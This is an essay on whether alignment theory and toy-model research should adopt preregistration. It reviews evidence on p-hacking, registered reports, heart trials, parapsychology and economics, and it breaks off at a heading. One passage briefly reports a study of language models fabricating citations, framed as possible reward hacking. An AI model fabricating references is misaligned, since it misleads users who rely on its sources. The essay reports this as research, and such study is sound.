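# Should theoretical and toy-model alignment research adopt preregistration and registered falsifiers?

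## Preregistration, toy models and the case for combining them

Preregistration means putting a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a dated record before anyone knows the results. Medicine adopted it first, followed by psychology and economics after many of their published findings failed to hold up when other teams repeated the work. AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, partly through mathematical proofs and experiments on very small neural networks. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration and recommends that they do. Whether this recommendation suits proofs and experiments on very small networks depends on how false claims get into a field's literature.

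### How a study finds an effect that does not exist

In 2011 three psychologists ran a real experiment that appeared to show that listening to a Beatles song made people almost a year and a half younger. Some volunteers listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" and others to a track called "Kalimba". After an adjustment for the age of each volunteer's father, the average age was 20.1 years in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the other (p = 0.040), according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientific “freedom” and the Fountain of Youth*.

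A hypothesis test starts from the assumption that the song has no effect (the null hypothesis). The p-value is the probability that chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. This threshold also sets the false-positive rate, which is how often a test finds an effect when there is none. If the song has no effect and each team runs one analysis that it chose beforehand, 5% of teams will still get a significant result.

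The guarantee fails once a team runs more than one analysis. Twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist give a 64% chance of at least one significant result, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. Several analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance rises more slowly there, but it does rise. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, the paper that reported the song experiment, simulated some ordinary choices: which of two outcomes to use, whether to recruit more people, whether to adjust for gender, whether to drop one of three conditions. Combining them took the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%, in the summary given by Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*

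Trying several analyses and reporting only the one that reaches significance is p-hacking. A team that stumbled on the age gap and then wrote an introduction predicting it would be HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". Publication bias can occur even when no team does anything wrong. Suppose twenty laboratories run the song study honestly, one gets a significant result by luck, and a journal publishes that one while the nineteen null results go unpublished. Forking paths are a subtler problem. A researcher may run only one analysis, in good faith, but would have run a different and equally defensible one had the data looked different. The 5% figure does not account for that flexibility either.

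### What researchers register, and where the idea came from

A basic preregistration can leave out a lot. Maziarz notes that ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of medical trials, at first collected very few details of a trial's design and nothing about its main outcome or analysis. In a pre-analysis plan, researchers set out in detail, in advance, how they will analyse the data. For the song study, they would have specified whether to adjust for the father's age and how many volunteers to recruit before stopping.

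With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the study starts. *Registered Reports* (Chambers, 2013) set out the procedure for the neuroscience journal *Cortex*. Authors submit an introduction, hypotheses, methods, an analysis pipeline and a calculation showing that the study has at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Editors send promising plans to reviewers. If a plan passes, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the authors follow the plan, share their raw data and interpret the findings sensibly. Authors may add analyses they thought of later if they label them as exploratory. Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, whereas confirmatory research tests a hypothesis on data not used to form it. A deviation is any difference between what the authors registered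 and what they did or reported.

Preregistration is older than the recent enthusiasm for it suggests. According to *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019), medical researchers set up the first trial registers in the 1960s to help them recruit patients, and began building registers to prevent the loss of null results only in the mid-1980s. In 1974 Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, argued that experimenters should write the paper first, leave the tables empty, and start work only once an editor had promised to publish the results. Johnson and a colleague then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which seems to have been the first journal to review plans before researchers collected data. It ran a version of Johnson's scheme from 1976 until the early 1990s. Parapsychologists had more reason than most to want such a defence, because critics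 had long accused them of selective reporting. As far as Wiseman and colleagues know, the journal did not keep the submitted plans, so nobody can now check how closely researchers followed them.

Chambers made the *Cortex* proposal in October 2012, when joining the editorial board. The publisher approved it in November, and the format opened on 1 May 2013, according to Chambers's announcement, *Scientific publishing as it was meant to be* (2013). More than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists. Chambers conceded from the start that the format would not suit every kind of scientific research.

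### The alignment research in question

Some alignment researchers prove theorems about idealised agents. They define an agent mathematically, for instance as something that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, and deduce whether it would, for example, let someone switch it off or tend to keep its options open. Others write simulations, setting the rules for a population of agents or a training process and observing what happens. Still others build toy models, which are small, simple systems that let them study one mechanism fully. Work on toy models usually involves a sweep, a set of runs that varies settings such as network width or learning rate. Researchers may repeat each run with new seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, to see how much chance affects the result.

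A well-known toy model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The paper addresses a puzzle in interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to read. One explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular person.

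To find out whether this can happen at all, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs whose features they knew exactly. Each input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number m of dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is the matrix of weights that does the squeezing, its transpose Wᵀ does the rebuilding, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, in which each feature counts according to its importance Iᵢ:

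L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the network stores the difference between the two features. If only the first is active, the rebuilt list is (x₁, −x₁) before the ReLU and (x₁, 0) after it, which is exactly right. The network makes errors only when both features are active and partly cancel. At a sparsity of 90%, that happens in 1% of inputs, whereas a network that used its one dimension for the first feature would miss the second in 10% of inputs. If the features are equally important, the overlapping scheme's average squared error is about a tenth as large. Without the ReLU, the advantage disappears because the unwanted −x₁ stays in the output. A purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

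Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of features, their relative importance, the correlations between them, and the numbers of features and dimensions. With five features in two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They returned to two features in one dimension to map the boundary between these regimes. They trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, discarded the one with the highest error and averaged the others.

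"Toy Models of Superposition" draws five claims from these experiments: superposition occurs in trained networks; neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several can both form; networks can do at least some computation on overlapping features; a sharp phase change governs whether a feature goes into superposition; and the overlapping features settle into regular geometric shapes. The paper is cautious about larger systems, stating that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and presents the geometry as the least certain claim. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the work, and their comments appeared with the paper. The Redwood team noted that the phase diagrams looked quite different when they replaced ReLU with another activation function.

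The paper, now four years old, set off the attempt to untangle superposition in real language models by dictionary learning, which searches a network's activity for a large set of separate features, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts. Theorists also built on it. Hänni and colleagues proved that superposition helps a network emulate circuits efficiently, a result that *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites among several later accounts. Yet the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, so a toy result can replicate easily and still leave open the question that prompted it. Neurons can respond to several features even when the network has room for each one, and dictionary learning can find readable features where there is no superposition.

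### The argument for adoption

The closest existing case for preregistration in machine learning comes from Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a paper on experiments that treat language models as the participants in behavioural studies. Carried over to alignment theory and toy models, the argument has four premises:

1. Undisclosed flexibility and selective reporting produce false claims.
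2. Preregistration has reduced such claims in other fields.
3. Toy-model and theoretical alignment work is exposed to the same fault.
4. The gain from registering exceeds the cost in time and lost discovery.

Arithmetic and the song experiment both show that flexibility can produce false claims. To support the premise, we also need evidence that researchers use this freedom often, and that their doing so accounts for a good share of the findings that fail to replicate. Chambers cites an anonymous survey in which 72% of researchers admitted to fishing for significant p-values and 67% to reporting experiments selectively. But findings can also fail to replicate because samples are small, theories are vague, or effects really do change with minor details of a study's design. A registry would do much less about those causes.

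In other fields, registered studies report fewer positive results. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, for example, found significant results in 16% of registered parapsychology experiments and 46.6% of unregistered ones. This difference doesn't by itself show that registration reduces false positives, because researchers who register may pick different questions or run more careful studies to begin with. Showing that requires comparisons that separate the effect of registering from differences between the researchers, and evidence that authors kept to their plans.

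Alignment theory is the hardest case for the argument, because much of it involves no p-values. A valid proof cannot be a false positive, so if theorems are vulnerable, the weakness must lie in the choice of definitions and assumptions, which a theorist can adjust until the desired conclusion follows, or in the step from the idealised agent to a real AI system. To establish that toy models are vulnerable, one would have to show that researchers choose settings after seeing results, leave the discarded runs out of the paper, and would have reached another conclusion had they reported them. Vaccaro argues that the danger is greatest where an extra run takes almost no resources and many designs are defensible, and a small network trained on invented data seems to fit that description.

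Preregistration can help with some errors in interpretability research but not others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods found plausible explanations inside networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some of these errors come from running many tests without correcting for their number, and preregistration would help with those. According to the paper, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, even in toy models, and preregistering one of them does not make it correct.

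*Reproducibility* reports that preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects, though researchers who have used it recommend it on the whole. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, lists other drawbacks: the demands on reviewers' time, the work of writing up failures, and the risk of drawing attention to dangerous lines of research. It concludes that a registry is probably not worth building. Discoveries lost to preregistration are harder to count. Elhage and colleagues did not expect the pentagons and other shapes, and could not have named them in a plan. Vaccaro replies that registration allows exploration and only requires researchers to label it. That is formally true, but it answers the objection only if reviewers do not mark down papers labelled exploratory and researchers do not stop exploring.

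Finally, preregistration has to improve on less demanding alternatives. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure rather than preregistration, with six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers. Toy-model researchers can go further and release their code, which anyone can rerun in an afternoon. Vaccaro objects that released code reproduces only what the researcher kept, not the settings they tried and dropped. The case for registration in this field therefore depends on whether it would expose false claims that the code and an honest list of every run would not.

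## Whether preregistration reduced false positives in other fields

The second premise of the argument for adoption is that preregistration has reduced false claims in other fields. Nobody can count false claims directly without knowing which hypotheses are true, so most researchers have compared how often registered and unregistered studies report positive results, meaning results that support the study's own hypotheses.

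### What a count of positive results can show

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Their studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and undisclosed flexibility has raised their false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to 30%. The 100 true hypotheses then produce 80 positive results, and the 900 false ones produce 270. Of these 350 positive results, 77% are false.

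In a second field, half of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, the power is the same, and researchers keep their error rate at 5%. They get 400 true positives and 25 false ones. This field reports 425 positive results, compared with 350 in the first, but only 6% of them are false.

A drop in positive results can also mislead. If researchers in the second field turned to bolder ideas, so that only 10% of their hypotheses were true, they would get 80 true positives and 45 false ones. Their positive rate would fall from 42.5% to 12.5%, which could look like the effect of stricter methods even though their methods hadn't changed. The false share of their positive results would rise from 6% to 36%.

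In general, let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, w the power and α the actual false-positive rate. The positive rate is then

P = πw + (1 − π)α

and the share of positive results that are false is (1 − π)α / P. Preregistration aims to lower α. What researchers observe is P, which also depends on π and w, and on how many null results go unpublished. A lower P among registered studies is therefore good evidence of a lower α only if both groups test equally plausible hypotheses, with equal power, and publish their null results equally often.

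### Heart trials before and after registration

The sharpest drop in positive results comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. The investigators had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, but none of the earlier ones.

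All the later investigators registered their trials, so the comparison is not skewed by careful investigators being more likely to register. Few trials of this size go unpublished, so missing null results cannot account for much of the change.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, almost half could have reported a success. Registration may have worked by preventing that choice, but this is only indirect evidence that earlier investigators made it. Seven of the 30 earlier papers named no main outcome. Even if all seven were among the successes, that would leave 10 positive trials among the other 23, still a far higher rate than after 2000.

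One weakness of Kaplan and Irvin's study is that they counted a trial as registered if its investigators registered it before publication, which could be years after the trial began. The law that created ClinicalTrials.gov dates from 1997, and 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before then. Investigators probably registered many of these trials after they had begun.

The trials also changed in what they measured. Going by the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something intermediate, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can often change more easily than it can prevent deaths. Only four of the later trials did. This change does not explain the drop, because among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

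Other changes between the earlier and later trials may also explain the fall in positive results. Routine heart care improved, which alone could lower the positive rate without changing the error rate, because it makes real benefits from new treatments rarer and smaller. The NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Reporting standards also tightened, with 14 of the 25 later papers including a diagram accounting for the participants at each stage, compared with 5 of the 30 earlier ones. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, so Kaplan and Irvin could discount the explanation that later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead. They state that their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

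Other medical evidence is mixed. Wiseman and Watt cite one comparison of registered and unregistered trials that found no difference in outcomes. They also cite two that found larger effects in unregistered trials, one covering trials in Cochrane reviews and the other covering orthodontic trials.

### Reviewed and unreviewed plans in psychology

In psychology, the result depends on what researchers count as registered. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) combined registered reports with studies that had a posted but unreviewed plan, as did a later study by Toth and colleagues. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports. The studies also counted hypotheses differently,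 so figures within a row below are more comparable than figures within a column.

| Comparison | What counted as registered | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration without journal review | 69% | 68% |

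The 96% positive rate in ordinary papers is itself a sign of distortion. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of results would be positive. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need very large samples and theories that were almost always right, and their samples are often too small. Part of the excess arises because the team counted partly supported hypotheses as positive, a rule described in *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier account of the same project. But they applied the same rule to registered reports, where the rate was 44%.

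Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers drawn at random from those containing a phrase such as "test the hypothesis". They did not match the two groups on journal or topic. For a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, as close as possible in topic, design and population. The registered reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses. O'Mahony also checked 12 papers of each kind for HARKing and found some evidence of it in the ordinary papers and none in the registered reports. That sample is too small to settle the matter.

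Expert ratings suggest that the low positive rate in registered reports isn't the result of weak studies failing to detect real effects. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review registered reports alongside ordinary papers on similar topics. The reviewers rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity.

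Preregistration without journal review has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues took 193 studies that had earned a badge or a $1,000 prize for preregistering, and paired each with an unregistered study on a related topic from the same year. They expected the registered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but could not confirm any of these predictions. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.29 in registered studies and 0.36 in the others, a difference that chance could explain. The registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116, and more of them used a power analysis to decide how large a sample they needed (55% against 23%).

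The similar positive rates, 69% and 68%, don't settle whether preregistration reduced false positives. Converted into percentages, the 99% confidence interval allows a rate of about 55% to 79% among registered studies. Larger samples could also have hidden a drop in false positives, because they give a study more power and so raise the number of true positives. Van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size and still found no difference.

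A bigger worry is that the team counted results differently for the two groups. For registered studies, they counted the results of the hypotheses in the plan. Unregistered studies had no plan, so they counted every result except checks and exploratory tests. Secondary results are probably positive less often than a paper's main claim, so this rule may have lowered the share of positive results in unregistered studies and hidden a real gap between the groups.

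Schäfer and Schwarz found some evidence in favour of unreviewed plans. Most of their registered effects came from studies not labelled as registered reports. Those effects averaged 0.22, close to the 0.18 in registered reports, while the median effect in unregistered papers was 0.36. But they sampled papers from across psychology without matching them by topic, so the gap may exist because preregistration spread faster in subfields where effects are small.

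### Parapsychology as a test case

Parapsychology is useful here because we can make a good guess at π. If nobody has psychic abilities, π is zero and the formula reduces to P = α. Every positive result is then false, so fewer positive results mean fewer false positives.

Wiseman and Watt reported that 16% of 100 hypotheses from studies on the registry of the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh were supported, against 46.6% of 204 hypotheses from unregistered experiments. The gap remains when counting experiments, since 33% of the registered ones supported at least one hypothesis, against 63% of the unregistered ones. They also reported that in the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, 8.4% of findings in registered reports were significant, against 28.4% in other papers.

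Even the registered rate of 16%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 25%, is higher than the roughly 5% expected from honest tests of an effect that does not exist. If psychic abilities do not exist, some problem that registration does not fix was producing false positives. Wiseman and Watt mention two possible problems: poor randomisation, and sensory leakage, which means that participants pick up the answer through their ordinary senses. Missing results may also have raised the rate, since only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies on the registry had posted results.

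The Edinburgh registry is unusually strict. Its administrators review every confirmatory plan and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. They then post the plan publicly, and authors cannot change or withdraw it once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt suggest that this scrutiny explains why they found a difference where van den Akker and colleagues did not. That is plausible, but the two studies also differ in field and counting rules. Wiseman and Watt label all of their analyses exploratory, and Watt co-founded the registry.

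### Bare registration and detailed plans in economics

Economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, because the American Economic Association's registry requires only a few details and makes a pre-analysis plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this to study registration and pre-analysis plans separately. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Authors had registered 83 of the trials before completion, and 44 of those registrations included a plan.

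Brodeur and colleagues looked at results near the threshold of significance rather than counting all positive results. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a result is significant at the 5% level when its z-statistic exceeds about 1.96 in absolute value. If researchers keep adjusting an analysis until the result is significant, many results will land just above 1.96 and few just below. This method is less vulnerable to the problem in the 1,000-hypothesis example because it doesn't require the registered and unregistered trials to have equally plausible hypotheses overall, but it misses p-hacking that carries a result well past the threshold.

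Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among results close to the significance threshold, those from registered trials were two percentage points less likely to be significant, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.449). Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as null ones in registered trials, and 1.67 times as likely in unregistered trials. They cite an unpublished study of medical journals by Fang and Humphreys, which likewise found no change near the significance thresholds after journals began to require registration.

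Plans looked more useful. Among results close to the 5% threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in registered trials with a plan than in those without one. Significant results were an estimated 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones when trials had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when they didn't. But there was no such difference at the 10% threshold, and Brodeur and colleagues had not preregistered this part of their study and describe it as exploratory.

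The paper mentions only in a footnote that, near the threshold, trials with a plan did no better than unregistered trials. If plans were preventing p-hacking, we would expect an improvement there too. The gap between registered trials with and without plans may come mostly from those without plans being unusually bad. Some researchers may have registered only to satisfy a journal and kept the entry vague. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that selection or other unmeasured differences could be responsible. The publication-bias estimates are somewhat more favorable to plans, at 1.38 for trials with plans and 1.67 for unregistered trials.

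Randomised trials in economics may also have limited room for improvement, because they suffer less from p-hacking than other work. Using the same method, an earlier study by Brodeur and colleagues estimated that significant results were 4.72 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones in studies that use instrumental variables, a technique for inferring causes without an experiment. Registration might help more in those studies, but few researchers register them.

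### Who registers, and what they register

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to register or not. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that people who choose to preregister may be more junior, more conscientious or more concerned about good practice, so a simple comparison may attribute the effects of those traits to registration. In economics, articles in the five most prestigious journals were about 25 percentage points more likely to report registered trials, but those journals also differ in what they accept.

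Researchers may also register different kinds of study. For example, they may register more replications, and people often replicate findings they already doubt. That would lower π among registered studies, and with it the positive rate.

*Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of 515 studies relating brain measures to psychological variables, shows how much a few replications could affect a comparison between preregistered and other studies. Of the 26 preregistered studies, 21 (81%) reported a significant association, compared with 475 of the other 489 (97%). The two groups had similar sample sizes. The review includes only three replications, all preregistered. If all three had null results, excluding them would raise the preregistered rate to 91% and remove more than half of the gap. The same concern applies to registered reports, which psychologists adopted partly to organise replications.

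Other reforms arrived alongside registration. Medical journals adopted stricter reporting rules around the time they began requiring registration. Psychologists who preregister also use larger samples, and O'Mahony found that registered reports were more likely to have shared data and materials. A registered report combines a preregistered plan with early peer review and guaranteed publication.

A more direct test would replicate many registered and unregistered findings and compare how often each kind held up. Replication has its own errors, but it measures false positives much more closely than counting positive results does. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a large project published in *Nature*, gives a baseline for papers from 2009 to 2018. Its replications succeeded for 55% of 274 claims and for about half of the 164 papers they came from. This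 baseline alone does not show whether registered findings replicate more often.

### The retraction of Protzko and colleagues' paper

In 2023, a paper by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to supply the missing evidence. According to *the decline effect*, a Center for Open Science essay by one of the paper's authors, the project grew out of a 2012 meeting about the "decline effect", the tendency of findings to fade as researchers investigate them further. Four laboratories agreed to test each of their promising new findings in a preregistered confirmatory study with a large sample, after which all four would try to replicate it.

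The paper covered 16 discoveries and reported a replication rate of 86%. It presented this as grounds for confidence in preregistration, large samples and openness about methods. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, itself a registered report, soon cited the 86% as evidence that preregistration and similar practices can drastically raise replication rates.

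The design could not support that conclusion, even if every number was right, because all 16 discoveries went through the same process and there was no comparison group. The laboratories may have chosen effects that were easy to replicate, or the large samples alone may have produced the result.

The paper also stated that its authors had preregistered all of their analyses, which Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) disputed in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. The registered plan did not mention a link between rigorous methods and replicability, or specify how the team would measure replicability. The team had originally set out to study the decline effect. The definition of replicability they eventually used was also generous, counting any replication that reached significance in the predicted direction, including a laboratory's replications of its own discoveries.

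For *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman searched the project's public files for the missing plan. Hullman found one document from 2018 and another from 2019, but neither described the paper's main analysis. The notebooks containing that analysis appeared about a year after the second document. Hullman later reviewed the case for the journal.

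*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Hullman, 2024) quotes the retraction notice, which refers to a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim". The notice also says the authors chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported both incompletely. The authors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote the Beatles-song paper that did much to publicise p-hacking.

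The retraction removes a prominent piece of support for preregistration, but it does not show that the 16 discoveries were false. The public record helped critics compare the paper's claims with dated plans, but this happened only after publication. Hullman suspects that the authors' reputation made reviewers less inclined to look for the plan. If readers trust the word "preregistered" without checking, a false claim of registration can make a weak result more persuasive than it would be with no registration.

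### How well the evidence supports each practice

In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues recently reviewed much of this evidence to decide what their own field should do. They judge the evidence for preregistration mixed and the evidence for registered reports much clearer. That ranking seems right, but it adds no independent support, because they found no research on the effects of either practice within ecology. By one informal survey, fewer than 1% of ecology and evolution studies in 2023 included a preregistration. They also mistakenly describe the 69% and 68% in van den Akker and colleagues' study as rates of null results, when they are rates of positive results.

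For registered reports, the premise has fairly strong support. They report positive results much less often than ordinary papers do, and this holds in several samples, including O'Mahony's matched one. It is less clear how much of the difference reflects fewer false positives. If journals simply began publishing the null results they used to reject, the positive rate would fall sharply, yet every false positive would still be in print. Readers would benefit from seeing the failures next to the successes, but no individual positive result would be more trustworthy. Counts of positive results cannot separate this benefit from a reduction in p-hacking.

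There is moderate evidence that requiring trials to register their main outcome reduces false positives. The heart trials show a very large change and suggest a plausible mechanism, but they all had the same funder, and the evidence is a single before-and-after comparison from a period when much else changed. A strict registry that reviews study plans has had promising results in parapsychology, where positive results are probably false, but this evidence comes from one small field, and studies were not randomly assigned to the registry.

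The evidence that detailed pre-analysis plans reduce false positives is weak. In economics, studies with these plans did better than studies with vague registrations, but near the significance threshold they did no better than unregistered studies. In psychology, preregistration without outside review seems to go with larger samples, which is a gain, but there is no consistent evidence that it reduces false positives. Registry entries with no analysis plan have the least support, since Brodeur and colleagues found almost no difference between registered and unregistered trials.

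## What makes a registration binding

Registered reports and strict registries have a better record than bare registry entries, probably because they bind researchers more firmly. A registration constrains researchers only if the plan is specific enough to rule out some analyses and results, outsiders can verify that it came before the results, and someone compares the finished paper with the plan.

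### What a plan has to rule out

*Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 choices that psychologists can exploit to reach a significant result. To close them all off, a plan would have to describe every step from the hypothesis to the final report (specific), allow only one interpretation of each step (precise), and exclude any step it does not list (exhaustive).

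Suppose a researcher registers this plan: "We will train small networks at a range of sparsities and test whether superposition appears suddenly." The plan isn't specific, because it omits the sparsities and the number of networks. It isn't precise, because "suddenly" could mean a jump between neighbouring sparsities or a steep curve. It isn't exhaustive, because the researcher could also try a second activation function and report whichever gave the sharper change. In a stricter plan, the researcher might list twenty sparsities, commit to averaging ten seeds at each, state how large a jump would count as sudden, and rule out any other runs.

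Real plans usually leave more open. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) scored psychologists' plans on 29 of the 34 choices. Many plans did not specify when to stop collecting data or what would count as an outlier. The team left out the other five because nobody can judge them from a plan alone. One is failing to report unsuccessful studies, so even a perfect plan does not protect readers against it.

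*Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 preregistered meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of earlier studies. The median plan covered 13 of 23 important decisions. Almost every plan named the outcomes of interest and the eligible kinds of study. Only 63% specified the statistical model, and 18% explained how the researchers would handle several effects from the same study.

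A plan can also fix one part of a study and leave the rest open. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) tested how language models choose clues in a task based on a board game. Huynh fixed the test items, the scoring rule and a set of robustness checks before running any model, but did not register the measurements that the paper reports. Huynh acknowledges this: "The measurements are post hoc; the instrument is not." Fixing the test in advance kept Huynh from adjusting it until the models produced an interesting score, but Huynh could still choose which comparisons to emphasise afterwards. The main finding, that models can respond reliably to their input while scoring no better than random choice, rests on such comparisons. A toy-model researcher who registered a training set-up but no expected result would be in the same position.

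### Departures from the plan

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. Two had no deviations, one disclosed all of its deviations, 15 disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found slightly better results, with 28% of a small sample of papers either following the plan or disclosing every deviation.

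*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, found similar problems in a much larger sample of 300 preregistered studies published between 2017 and 2020. Some researchers had departed from their plans in how they measured or manipulated variables, collected data, modelled the data or decided what counted as support, and they often did not report the changes. Medicine has the same trouble despite its longer experience with registration. In the uniAKTUELL interview *Transparency in clinical trials*, the psychologist Jamie Cummins cites a study of 122 trial publications in which 62% had added, changed or dropped at least one main outcome.

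All 100 of the meta-analyses deviated from their plans, with a median of nine deviations each, eight of them undisclosed. These counts partly reflect vague plans, because Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues counted a deviation when a planned decision was changed or missing from the paper, and also when the paper reported a decision that was not in the plan. The median plan omitted ten of the 23 decisions, so a team that reported those decisions fully in its paper could have up to ten deviations without breaking any commitment. Even so, readers cannot tell whether the team made those decisions before or after seeing the data.

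*When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) describes good reasons to depart from a plan, including unforeseen events, mistakes in the plan and false assumptions. Lakens recommends that researchers consider how a deviation affects the 
validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, which is how likely the test was to show that the claim is false if it is false. A change made after seeing the data can reduce severity while making the conclusion more valid. Judging deviations this way takes readers more work than sorting analyses into confirmatory and exploratory, but Rubin (2025) points out that this distinction has no agreed formal definition in statistics or philosophy.

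Sticking rigidly to a registered analysis can be a mistake. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) applied ideas from the physics of insulators to shrinking language models, and committed to numerical predictions before running each pilot study. One prediction was a correlation of at least 0.40 between two measurements taken across a network's layers. The result was 0.523, which counted as a pass. Lu later found that, on average, 84% of the positions in the texts used for one measurement were padding. Without the padding, the correlation fell to 0.047. Lu made this correction after seeing the result, but keeping the original analysis would have left a false positive in the paper.

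Because Lu reported both numbers, readers can see how the change affected the result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) also reports both a registered and a corrected result. It tests whether asking language models for citations increases fabricated references more than asking for a longer answer does. The difference was 12.6 percentage points with the registered analysis and 28.4 points with the corrected one. The effect appears either way, but more than half of the larger figure depends on the correction.

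*Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) argues that a preregistration is still valuable when researchers deviate from it, as long as they document the deviations well. Papers can easily fall short of that standard. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, lists its main deviations but leaves the smaller ones in a log available on request, so readers who don't request it have to trust that the smaller ones made no difference.

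### What a timestamp proves

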